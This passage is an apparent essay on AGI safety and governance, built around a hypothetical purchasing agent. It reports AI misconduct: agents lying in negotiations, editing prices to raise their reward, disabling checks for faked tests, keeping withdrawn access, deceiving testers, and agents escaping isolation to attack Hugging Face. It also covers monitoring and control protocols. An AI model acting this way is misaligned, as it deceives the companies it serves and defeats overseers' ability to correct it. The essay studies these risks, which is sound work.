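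For a program that flags possible bleeding in brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. The updated program would still have to catch at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed test set and raise no more false alarms than before. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application; otherwise, the manufacturer keeps the old version. An update that also looked for tumours would be outside the plan, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

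The paper company could write such a plan for version 4, which might allow monthly updates if each new version completes January's 300 simulated negotiations without lying. If every month's candidate lied in 1% of negotiations, each would have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of twelve would pass is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With 900 negotiations per test, that chance drops to roughly 0.1%. More testing can therefore offset the repeated chances to pass by luck, at least for properties someone thought to test.

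A test protocol can't cover a change that is described only by its result. "Reads scans from new scanners" tells testers what will change, but an agent told to find "cheaper ways to buy" might do so through a lie that no test covers or a new use of the stock database. Someone also needs time to run the protocol between training and release, and an agent built on the Alberta Plan leaves no such gap because it learns at every step.

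The idea still applies to whatever the company can list. A plan could fix the agent's tools, its spending limit, its approved suppliers and the databases it may change, and allow any learning that stays within those limits. The approval would then cover a set of permissions instead of a task. This would work well for payments but badly for email, because an agent that is allowed to email a supplier can write almost anything.

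### Google DeepMind's plan for AGI

Because general systems have no fixed task, their developers have had to organise safeguards around something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Shane Legg, organises them by the source of the harm. It covers harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, from AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts these harms into four areas, which are easier to see in the warehouse example.

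- Misuse: a user tells the system to do harm that its developer doesn't want. An employee has the purchasing agent forge invoices.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly does harm that its developer doesn't want. The agent invents a rival offer although it has the information that the offer is false and lying forbidden.
- Mistakes: the system does harm without knowing it. The agent orders the wrong paper because of an error in a catalogue.
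- Structural risks: harm comes from many people or systems together, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. The agents of fifty companies react to one another's orders and drive up the price of paper.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even a bias trained into the model as a kind of instinct. They also note that the risk areas overlap. They concentrate on misuse, where the user is the adversary, and misalignment, where the AI is. They expect ordinary engineering practices, such as releasing a system in stages and keeping it away from extreme stakes, to handle most mistakes. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone.

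The plan for preventing misuse is to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, to restrict who can use them and stop outsiders from stealing the model. The first of two defences against misalignment is to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals. This requires good feedback even on work that people can't easily judge, so other AI systems help the human overseers, a method known as amplified oversight. Developers also have to find out which situations the training must include for the model to behave well in others.

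The other line assumes that training has failed. The developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, limits its access and monitors what it does. Shah and colleagues warn against using the monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. None of these measures depends on knowing the agent's task. For example, preventing the purchasing agent from altering the list prices that determine its reward is useful whatever it is buying.

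The plan depends on four assumptions about how AGI will arrive:

1. No fundamental barrier keeps AI at human level, so people can't rely on human overseers alone.
2. Powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030, so the safeguards have to suit today's training methods.
3. AI that automates research could speed up further progress, leaving little time to react.
4. Capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them.

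The safeguards depend most on the fourth assumption, that each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, because it would let developers test safeguards on today's systems and correct them before tomorrow's. But Shah and colleagues mean that progress is gradual relative to the effort put in, not relative to time. If the third assumption also holds, several generations could go by in the time it takes to investigate one failure. They reply that AI would have to do more of the safety work, which helps only if people have good reason to trust that AI.

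They cover some forms of self-improvement but leave goal drift, a gradual change in what a system pursues, to future work. That is reasonable for version 3, but goal drift is the main worry for version 4.

### Safety cases

The plan ends with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A certificate records that a product passed a list of tests, so someone has to know which tests belong on the list. With a safety case, the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough, and critics can challenge any step of the argument.

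The argument that a system is safe can change as systems improve. The simplest argument is that the system can't do serious harm even if it tries (inability). Once that stops being true, a developer can argue that the safeguards would hold even if the system were hostile (control). The hardest argument to make is that the system won't do harm even though it could.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline an argument of the hardest kind for a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. During training, two AI systems debate an answer, a human judge decides who is right, and the winner gets the reward. The safety case then makes four claims:

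1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small after release, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

In the third claim, continued training after release, usually a source of worry, is a safeguard because it corrects the agent as its questions change. The reward makes the difference, since Buhl and colleagues assume one that reliably favours honest answers, while version 4 is rewarded for saving money.

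The fourth claim has a mathematical form, close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's limit on what an agent can change between inspections. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions before retraining can correct the agent. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. If no paper order can lose more than $400 and the company retrains after every 50 orders, ρ × k is $20,000, which a large company can survive. One contract that could lose $2 million would break the condition on its own. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a fully aligned agent, grows no faster than in proportion to

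ρ × k × √T

When the number of decisions, T, rises from 100 to 10,000, √T rises from 10 to 100. The limit on the total loss therefore grows tenfold while the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

To keep the stakes low, Buhl and colleagues put the agent in an offline data centre, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and then reset everything. A second copy talks to the developers but can't run code. These restrictions limit what the agent can reach without specifying its task. But Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. One gap is that an agent might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody knows how to rule that out.

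### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is slightly less demanding than requiring a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an aspiration. The company concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

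OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to avoid rewarding models for gaming their tasks, to strengthen the isolated environments in which models train, and to keep records that an agent can't alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, each with the power to veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers in charge of a run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alarm in time.

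OpenAI seems to have acted on part of this. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that, by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which is probably easier to safeguard than deployment. Even if the model has no fixed task, a training run has a known setting. The developer decides which computers the model can reach, and OpenAI now thinks that frontier training should take place without live internet access. A released agent, by contrast, reads strangers' emails and works on customers' machines. OpenAI relies most on containment during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and relies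 more on alignment as the model gains access to the world. The evidence of alignment therefore has to be strongest for deployment, where testers are least able to reproduce the conditions.

A safety case also needs review by people who don't work for the company that wrote it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo is allowed to explain how these limits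 affect its conclusions, so readers can see where the argument is incomplete.

### Looking for risks in an aircraft that doesn't exist

A safety case starts from a list of hazards, but there are no accident reports to draw on for an AGI that nobody has built. In *When tomorrow comes*, human factors researcher Paul Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to draw up such a list for an imagined future in which an AGI runs an uncrewed combat aircraft. They looked for ways the whole system, including the people in it, could fail.

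The analysts used two methods. In work domain analysis, they draw a diagram that links a system's overall purposes to the values it should respect, the functions it has to perform and the equipment it uses. They then "break" each node in turn and ask what would follow if, for example, the system no longer respected one of the values. In the second method, EAST, they map the tasks, the people and machines that carry them out, and the information that passes between them, then break the links. In the paper company's warehouse, they would break the link between the stock count and the purchasing agent and ask what the agent orders when the count is late or wrong.

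In a summary of the work, Salmon, Baber and colleagues group the risks for the aircraft in five categories:

- sub-optimal performance, where the system does its job badly;
- goal alignment, where it pursues a goal at the expense of other things that matter;
- super-intelligence, where it outgrows people's ability to manage it;
- over-control;
- enfeeblement, where people lose skills or influence because they rely on the machine.

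Existing procedures for designing defence equipment can deal with most of the performance risks. The researchers consider goal alignment and super-intelligence new to conventional safety management, and propose controls on developers, inside the AGI and in the wider organisation. An earlier version of the study, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), found that the most critical risks don't come from poor performance. A test programme that only checked whether the aircraft completed its missions would miss them.

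It's harder to know how much to trust the list. The methods identify what could happen but not how likely it is, and the analysts assumed that the system would be super-intelligent. In *Summoning the demon?*, Read and Salmon applied three methods to the aircraft and reached the same conclusion about the critical risks, but the same research group was studying the same imagined machine, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

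The diagrams also need a purpose at the top. A combat aircraft and a road network each have one. *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2022) applies the broken-links method to an AGI that manages road traffic. Both this study and the combat aircraft study examine a general system in a fixed role, so the approach is useful to an organisation deciding whether to give an AGI a particular job, but much less useful to a developer who sells the same AGI for every job.

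### Agents too capable to test

All these safeguards assume that testing a system is both safe and informative. In "Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents" (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that for some agents it may be neither. They focus on long-term planning agents, which choose between plans by how well each would serve a goal over a long period. Such agents are usually built with reinforcement learning.

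Testing whether such an agent would escape human control is dangerous if the test gives it a real opportunity to escape. Without that opportunity, a sufficiently capable agent may recognise that it can't escape and behave well until it can. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the agent wouldn't escape, and more testing of the same kind doesn't make that evidence much stronger.

They conclude that governments should not let developers build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. A regulator can't find that level by testing finished agents, so it would estimate what resources, such as computing power, a dangerous agent would take to build, and control those. Developers would have to report their use of these resources well before reaching the limit.

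The attack on Hugging Face supports part of the argument, because it happened during an evaluation. It fits the part about hidden intentions less well, because the agents misbehaved while being tested and investigators could reconstruct much of what they did. Defenders of the proposal can answer that a more capable agent would have left less evidence.

The most direct objection comes from Shah and colleagues' assumption of continuity. If capability grows gradually, developers will encounter agents that deceive their testers badly before any that do it well, and can use the clumsy ones to improve their methods. This is plausible, but it requires developers to slow down when they find the clumsy ones, and it requires that training doesn't remove the visible failures while leaving the skilful deception in place.

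"Long-term" is also hard to define. In reinforcement learning, one possible measure is the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of its full value, while with γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. A regulator could limit γ, but a step might be one word or one day's work. A language model trained only on short tasks might also carry out a year-long plan if a user asked for one and the software running it kept its notes. A limit on computing power is easier to check, though better algorithms would let developers build more capable agents under the same limit. A ban in one country may also just move the work to another.

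OpenAI has since proposed a milder rule that also uses thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman want common standards that require a company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set capability level. They also want to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with society able to raise the limit as safety methods improve. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. Cohen and his co-authors would forbid an agent above the threshold, whereas OpenAI would allow it once the developer had shown that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the rule.

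OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't capture what a harness adds, so the same model would get the same score as a chatbot and as the purchasing agent with a bank account. The restriction that Cohen and his co-authors propose would distinguish these cases, because it would apply to the agent if it planned far enough ahead, but not to an equally knowledgeable system that only predicts.

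## Could general AI be built without an autonomous agent?

If systems that only predict could do most of what people want from AGI, the paper company could use a system with as much purchasing knowledge as version 3 that never signs a contract.

In 2011, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky suggested that general AI could be built as a tool instead of an agent. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes him at length. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. The tool then displays the result, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, shows a route that the driver can reject. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most software, and that a general system in "tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

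### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned picturing advanced AI as a single rational mind with goals. He pointed out that developers produce AI systems through research, and that those systems perform tasks for people. His alternative is "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that together can do any task, so the collection as a whole is general. In a talk published by Effective Altruism (2018), Drexler said that the C for "comprehensive" "does the work of the G in AGI".

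The paper company might use one service to forecast demand, another to search for suppliers and a third to draft contracts. Each would receive a bounded task, return a result and stop. If the company began importing paper and needed customs forms, it would ask a development service to build and test a program to handle them. No service would have the open-ended instruction to keep purchasing costs down.

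In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of Drexler's report, Shah (2019) explains how general AI without an autonomous agent could exceed human ability. AI research would become a set of automated services, so AI would speed up the development of AI without any single system having to rewrite itself. Drexler treats agents as one useful product among many, which developers can build or leave out.

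The report appeared before language models showed how broad a single model can be, but a company can still give such a model one bounded task at a time and start it afresh for each. Coordinating the tasks is harder. Somebody has to notice that stock is low, ask for a supplier search and pass the result to the contract service. If a buyer does this, the company has Drexler's arrangement, but if a program does it with instructions to cut costs, the company has rebuilt version 3 out of smaller parts.

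### A system that explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would keep a single general system but remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has a preference for winning. A spam filter that only fits the evidence has no preference between outcomes, but it would acquire one if its engineers weighted one kind of mistake twice as heavily as the other. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by stating probabilities.

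It has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories that explain the data. It weights each theory by its simplicity, halving the weight for every extra bit of description (as in Legg and Hutter's measure), and by how probable the theory makes the data. The inference machine answers a question by averaging all the theories' predictions, using these weights.

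Suppose the purchasing agent wants to rewrite the stock database, and someone asks how likely this is to cause lasting damage. There are two theories, that the nightly backup works and that it stopped last week. The second takes three more bits to describe, so it starts with an eighth of the first theory's weight. But some odd log entries are four times as probable under the second theory, which raises its relative weight to a half. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are then 2/3 and 1/3. If the rewrite is harmless with a working backup and has a 60% chance of doing lasting damage without one, the answer is 1/3 × 60% = 20%. A system that used only the more likely theory would have reported no risk.

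No computer can go through every theory, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate the averages. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the one correct answer that the theories imply. They acknowledge that researchers had so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

The training text poses another problem, since the people who wrote it have goals and sometimes lie. A language model learns to continue the text as its writers would. The Scientist AI would instead record that someone wrote a sentence, and treat the sentence's truth as one possible reason they wrote it. If a supplier writes "this is our final price" in an email, the system would estimate how likely that is to be true. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder for a hidden plan to persist.

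The same system could check an agent's actions. Before the database rewrite goes ahead, the Scientist AI would consider the plausible readings of the company's safety rules and estimate the probability that the rewrite breaks at least one of them. With a threshold of 5%, a 20% risk would block the rewrite. Bengio and colleagues say that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent, since a more capable agent could find harmful actions that look safe. As a stopgap, they would adapt an existing language model, which would be much quicker than training a new system. But the checker would start from a model that had learned by imitating people.

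### LawZero's safety case

In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). That August LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case for the predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

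The case depends on a condition called consequence invariance, which says that training must never reward or select a predictor for what happens once people use its predictions. Engineers may not choose between two finished versions by checking which did better after release. Suppose the predictor forecasts a paper shortage, the company orders early and the shortage never comes. The current training run would not penalise the predictor for that forecast. Engineers could add the episode to the data for a later version, as one more fact to explain. The predictor can therefore forecast the effects of its own answers without training favouring answers for their effects.

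Bengio and colleagues then choose a harm and call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set amount. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R describes untrained predictors, whose parameters are still random. If they are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

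Assuming C is finite, the proof takes a few lines. The harder question is whether C and R are small, since nobody can calculate either directly. The argument for a small C is that training that ignores consequences should not favor dangerous predictors. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 risky messages to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

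The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. The figure could still mislead, because one false belief, such as that constant reassurance never hurts anyone, might produce all 10,000 errors together. The share of predictors with that belief could be far closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. Neural networks often make the same mistake across many similar inputs, so independence seems the most important assumption to test. The paper suggests a test in which researchers search for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small.

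Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper sets requirements for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but gives no finished method. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's research is now heading toward such agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

### Keeping the properties apart

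Another proposal doesn't need a new kind of AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he urges governments to "close the gates" to systems that combine all three and are smarter than people. This would still allow a self-driving car that is highly autonomous but narrow, or a very knowledgeable, broad adviser that doesn't act alone. The essay calls for hard global limits that keep general capability at about the human level, but it leaves open going further later, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion.

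The interactive version of the essay describes the systems of its time as highly intelligent and general, but limited in autonomy. Developers have since added much of the missing autonomy. Autonomy is harder to regulate than intelligence or generality because much of it comes from the harness. A government can limit the computing power used for training, which requires large data centres, but it can't tell from a data centre's size whether a customer will later connect the model to a bank account.

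Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face focused on that last step more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked the company. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grades systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | A forecast appears on the buyer's screen |
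| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | A high forecast moves an item to the urgent list |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model fills in an order form and submits it |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | The model haggles until it accepts a price |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model rewrites the stock database |

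Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control users give an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. If an agent can only fill in an order form, its mistakes can do limited harm, whereas an agent that writes and runs new code can do anything the computer permits. They grant that agents bring benefits at every level of autonomy but conclude that nobody should build agents of the second kind. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

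The general argument is sound, but the scale measures only one kind of control. A coding agent in a sealed test environment, with a person reviewing its work, ranks at the top. A program that can only fill in a payment form ranks two levels lower, even if the form accepts $10 million. Anyone using the scale to decide what to forbid would also have to consider permissions, and would find that the forbidden class includes many coding tools already in everyday use.

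### Would agents win anyway?

Branwen's essay makes the best-known case that none of this will last. Its economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If people account for a share h of the time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

In the essay's example, a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay (h = 0.5), so even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. As the program improves, the firm gains more by removing the person. People can also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking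 on the wrong square.

This argument implies that a firm using a general tool may lose to a competitor with an agent, but it gives no reason to think such a tool is impossible. Its strength depends on the work. A few seconds can be decisive in high-speed trading, but a paper company loses little if a buyer takes ten minutes to read a two-year contract, and could lose a lot if nobody reads it. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, "but the pressure will always be there". A law that applied to every competitor would remove much of the disadvantage of using a tool, but only where the law was in force.

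Branwen's second argument is that agents also learn better. An agent can choose its own data, and some data are much more informative than others. Suppose a supplier will accept any price above some secret limit between $0 and $1,024. An agent that always offers the midpoint of the remaining range halves it each time and finds the limit to within a dollar after ten offers. A system that can only study the results of ten random offers will, on average, narrow the range to about $170. The difference is even greater for a robot arm. Random movements almost never end in a successful grip, so a record of them may contain no success to learn from, whereas an agent can repeat and refine the movements that came closest.

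*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. An agent can do anything a tool can do by taking no action except to answer. The proof covers the best possible agent, but developers have only the agents that training produces, and an agent can go wrong in more ways than a tool can.

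The learning argument shows that a pure tool can be less capable, especially where the data don't exist until someone acts, but not that the learner needs free access to the world. Many of Branwen's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an input to examine or which training example to use next. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then surpassed people by playing against itself inside a computer. When a system needs real experiments, people can run them. Bengio and colleagues would have their system rank experiments by how much it expects the results to reduce its uncertainty, and people would carry out the ones they approved. This would be slower than letting an agent run the laboratory, so the economic argument for agents still applies.

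So far the market has moved in the direction Branwen predicted. By early 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were concentrating on general agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives much the same reasons for this as Branwen: agents make business sense, and users want them. LawZero's own interest in agents also fits this trend.

Branwen's prediction that tools would be less intelligent than agents has a more mixed record. Language models gained broad abilities without choosing their training data. Reinforcement learning later improved them a great deal, so the best current systems partly support the prediction. Competition has made agents common, but companies still sell the same models as chatbots, and many agents still stop for human approval before a consequential step.

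### A question-answerer in a loop

Even a company that sells only answers can't be sure its customers won't act on them automatically. Suppose the paper company asks a Scientist AI what a skilled buyer would do next to lower costs. A short script carries out the answer, adds the supplier's reply to the question and asks again. The combined system is an agent because the question contains a goal and the script keeps a record, even though the predictor itself still has no goal or memory. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could do this, deliberately or by accident.

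*Tools want to become agents* describes a less obvious way for a tool to become an agent. A user asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool itself may be the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A user who follows that plan turns the tool into an agent, even though the tool had no goal of becoming one.

Non-agentic general AI may still be possible, since without the script the predictor only answers questions. But the loop shows that this arrangement is unstable unless someone controls how people use the predictor. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can refuse suspicious series of questions, but it loses that ability once the model's parameters are public.

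An agent made this way might still be safer than one that learned from rewards, because people can read the script and a guardrail can check each step. But many small risks can add up. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the steps. If the company accepts a 2% risk of serious harm over 100 actions, each action can carry a risk of only about 0.02%. A guardrail that can tell a 20% risk from a 5% one may be no use here, because it would have to tell 0.1% from 0.02%.

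### When many bounded agents act as one

Drexler's services do not include a single general agent, but together they may still act as one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, each below the level of AGI. Companies already work this way, since a firm can design and build an aircraft that none of its employees could build alone. Markets also combine knowledge, because prices carry information between people who never meet. Narrow specialists can be cheaper to run than one general system, so the economic pressure that favours autonomy may also favour splitting the work.

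This gives Drexler some support, because it describes general capability without a general agent. But it also counts against the hope that a system made of bounded agents will itself be bounded. The warehouse might have three agents. One forecasts demand, one promises suppliers orders 25% larger than the forecast in return for a discount, and one places the promised orders. If the forecaster treats those orders as a sign of demand, a forecast of 40 boxes grows to almost 98 after four rounds, even though each agent does its own task correctly. Testing each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

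*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls this a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the system. The company could narrow the gap by testing the agents together, capping their combined orders and restricting which agents can send information to each other. The restrictions would also have to work in practice, unlike the isolation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

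## What AGI as a goal does to the discussion of harm

A manager who sees the general purchasing agent as office software will worry that it might pay a forged invoice or ignore a good supplier, while one who sees it as a step towards AGI is more likely to ask whether the company could still switch it off. Researchers mostly study these worries in separate literatures, with different lists of harms. Critics of AGI as a goal think the term "AGI" makes this division worse, and that AI research would do better without it.

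### What the journals contained in 2020

In 2020 a team of human factors researchers, including Paul Salmon of the combat aircraft study, began reviewing scientific journal articles on the risks of AGI. They searched three databases for articles that paired a term such as "strong AI" with one such as "risk" or "safety", and reported the results in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021). The search found 136 records, 39 of them duplicates. Only 11 of the rest met the team's criteria, and the reference lists of those 11 led to five more.

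Half of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of model, two examined existing standards and laws, and one was a survey of public attitudes. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six categories. The last column of the table adds evidence that has appeared since.

| Category | What it covers | Evidence since the review |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from human control | Failures of containment, during development or later | Agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate attacked Hugging Face |
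| Unsafe goals | Goals that people set badly, or that go wrong as the system improves itself | Some coding agents disabled a check for faked tests; a customer-service agent learned to give away refunds |
| Unsafe development | A race to be first that produces poor systems | Mostly companies' own statements about competition |
| Poor ethics and values | Wrong morals, or no ability to reason about morals | Agents that had learned only from harmless tasks carried out more harmful requests |
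| Inadequate management | Standards and laws that don't suit AGI | The EU has an AI Act, but it is unclear how it treats an agent that finds its own new uses |
| Existential risks | Dangers to humanity as a whole | More theorems and arguments, but no direct observation |

McLean and colleagues thought the available evidence was poor. Only three of the 16 articles they reviewed described what the imagined system would do. Most risk assessment methods need at least a description of the system's tasks and goals, so the team doubted that anyone could forecast the risks accurately without one. None of the articles dealt with healthcare or defence, although a 2017 survey had found military connections in nine of 45 active AGI projects. Most of the 45 showed no identifiable engagement with safety.

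One of the 16 articles, by Barrett and Baum, shows the value and limits of a formal method called a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a disaster down into the conditions that would produce it. In a simplified version, disaster occurs if an AI system becomes far more capable than people, its containment fails, and its goals are unsafe. If the first condition has a 50% chance, the second a 40% chance given the first, and the third a 30% chance given both, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%.

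These figures are invented, and experts would dispute any others. A related article compared the views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, who disagree about whether containment would fail and whether people could make the goals safe. If one expert puts each of the last two chances at 10% and another puts each at 90%, their answers are 0.5% and about 40%. We can use the tree to find exactly where they disagree, but not to decide who is right.

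The count of 16 understates what researchers knew, because the team accepted only articles in peer-reviewed journals. That rule excluded books, preprints and conference papers, including Omohundro's paper on the basic drives of AI systems. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new work at conferences, but they defend the rule partly by arguing that governments rely on peer-reviewed work and may not take a risk seriously without it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the categories as one of its risk frameworks.

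The evidence has improved most where researchers could experiment on existing agents. Few of those agents would count as AGI, so applying the results to AGI takes a further argument. The review makes that argument harder by describing AGI as an autonomous agent that learns without supervision and matches or exceeds human intelligence. Because this description combines three properties, someone who reads that such a system might escape control can't tell whether the danger comes from its autonomy, its learning or its intelligence.

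### Harms from systems already in use

Discussions of existing AI products usually start from the people they affect. The harms include errors, discrimination, fraud, misinformation and effects on jobs. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, takes this approach to regulation. It first identifies the harm a policy addresses, starting with misinformation and disinformation.

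The warehouse shows how the two kinds of list differ.

| What happens | On the AGI list | On the list for systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the wrong paper because of an error in a catalogue | No clear place | Error |
| A fraudster gets the agent to pay a forged invoice | No clear place | Fraud |
| The agent ignores suppliers who write imperfect English | Perhaps poor values | Discrimination |
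| The buyer loses her job | One article covers professions, but there is no category | Effects on jobs |
| The agent edits list prices to raise its reward | Unsafe goals | Error, if somebody notices |
| The agent keeps a password after the company withdraws permission | Escape from human control | No clear place |

The AGI list is of little use to someone whom a system treats unfairly, because most of its categories describe what a machine might become and the last covers harm to humanity as a whole. The other list identifies the people harmed but tends to take the system's behaviour as given. Its categories cover what people do with a tool and what the tool gets wrong, but they don't easily fit a tool that acquires access nobody intended.

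It can also miss harm that occurs before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so a list of harms from released products would leave the attack out. Reporting rules can have a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's reporting duty has important limits, and that regulators should interpret the duty according to its purpose so that incidents like the Hugging Face attack don't go unreported. It illustrates the risk of underreporting with two other incidents from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and one involving an Australian government health portal.

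### Six traps

In *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argue that the goal makes it harder to choose good goals. Their co-authors include Margaret Mitchell, who also opposes fully autonomous agents. The paper names six traps that it says existed before AGI became fashionable and that talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word for different goals and think they agree.
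- Supercharging bad science: a vague goal is hard to test, so researchers can present almost any result as progress. One group described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality: a definition looks purely technical but contains a choice about what matters.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck decides which goal wins. The paper's examples include the pursuit of top benchmark scores.
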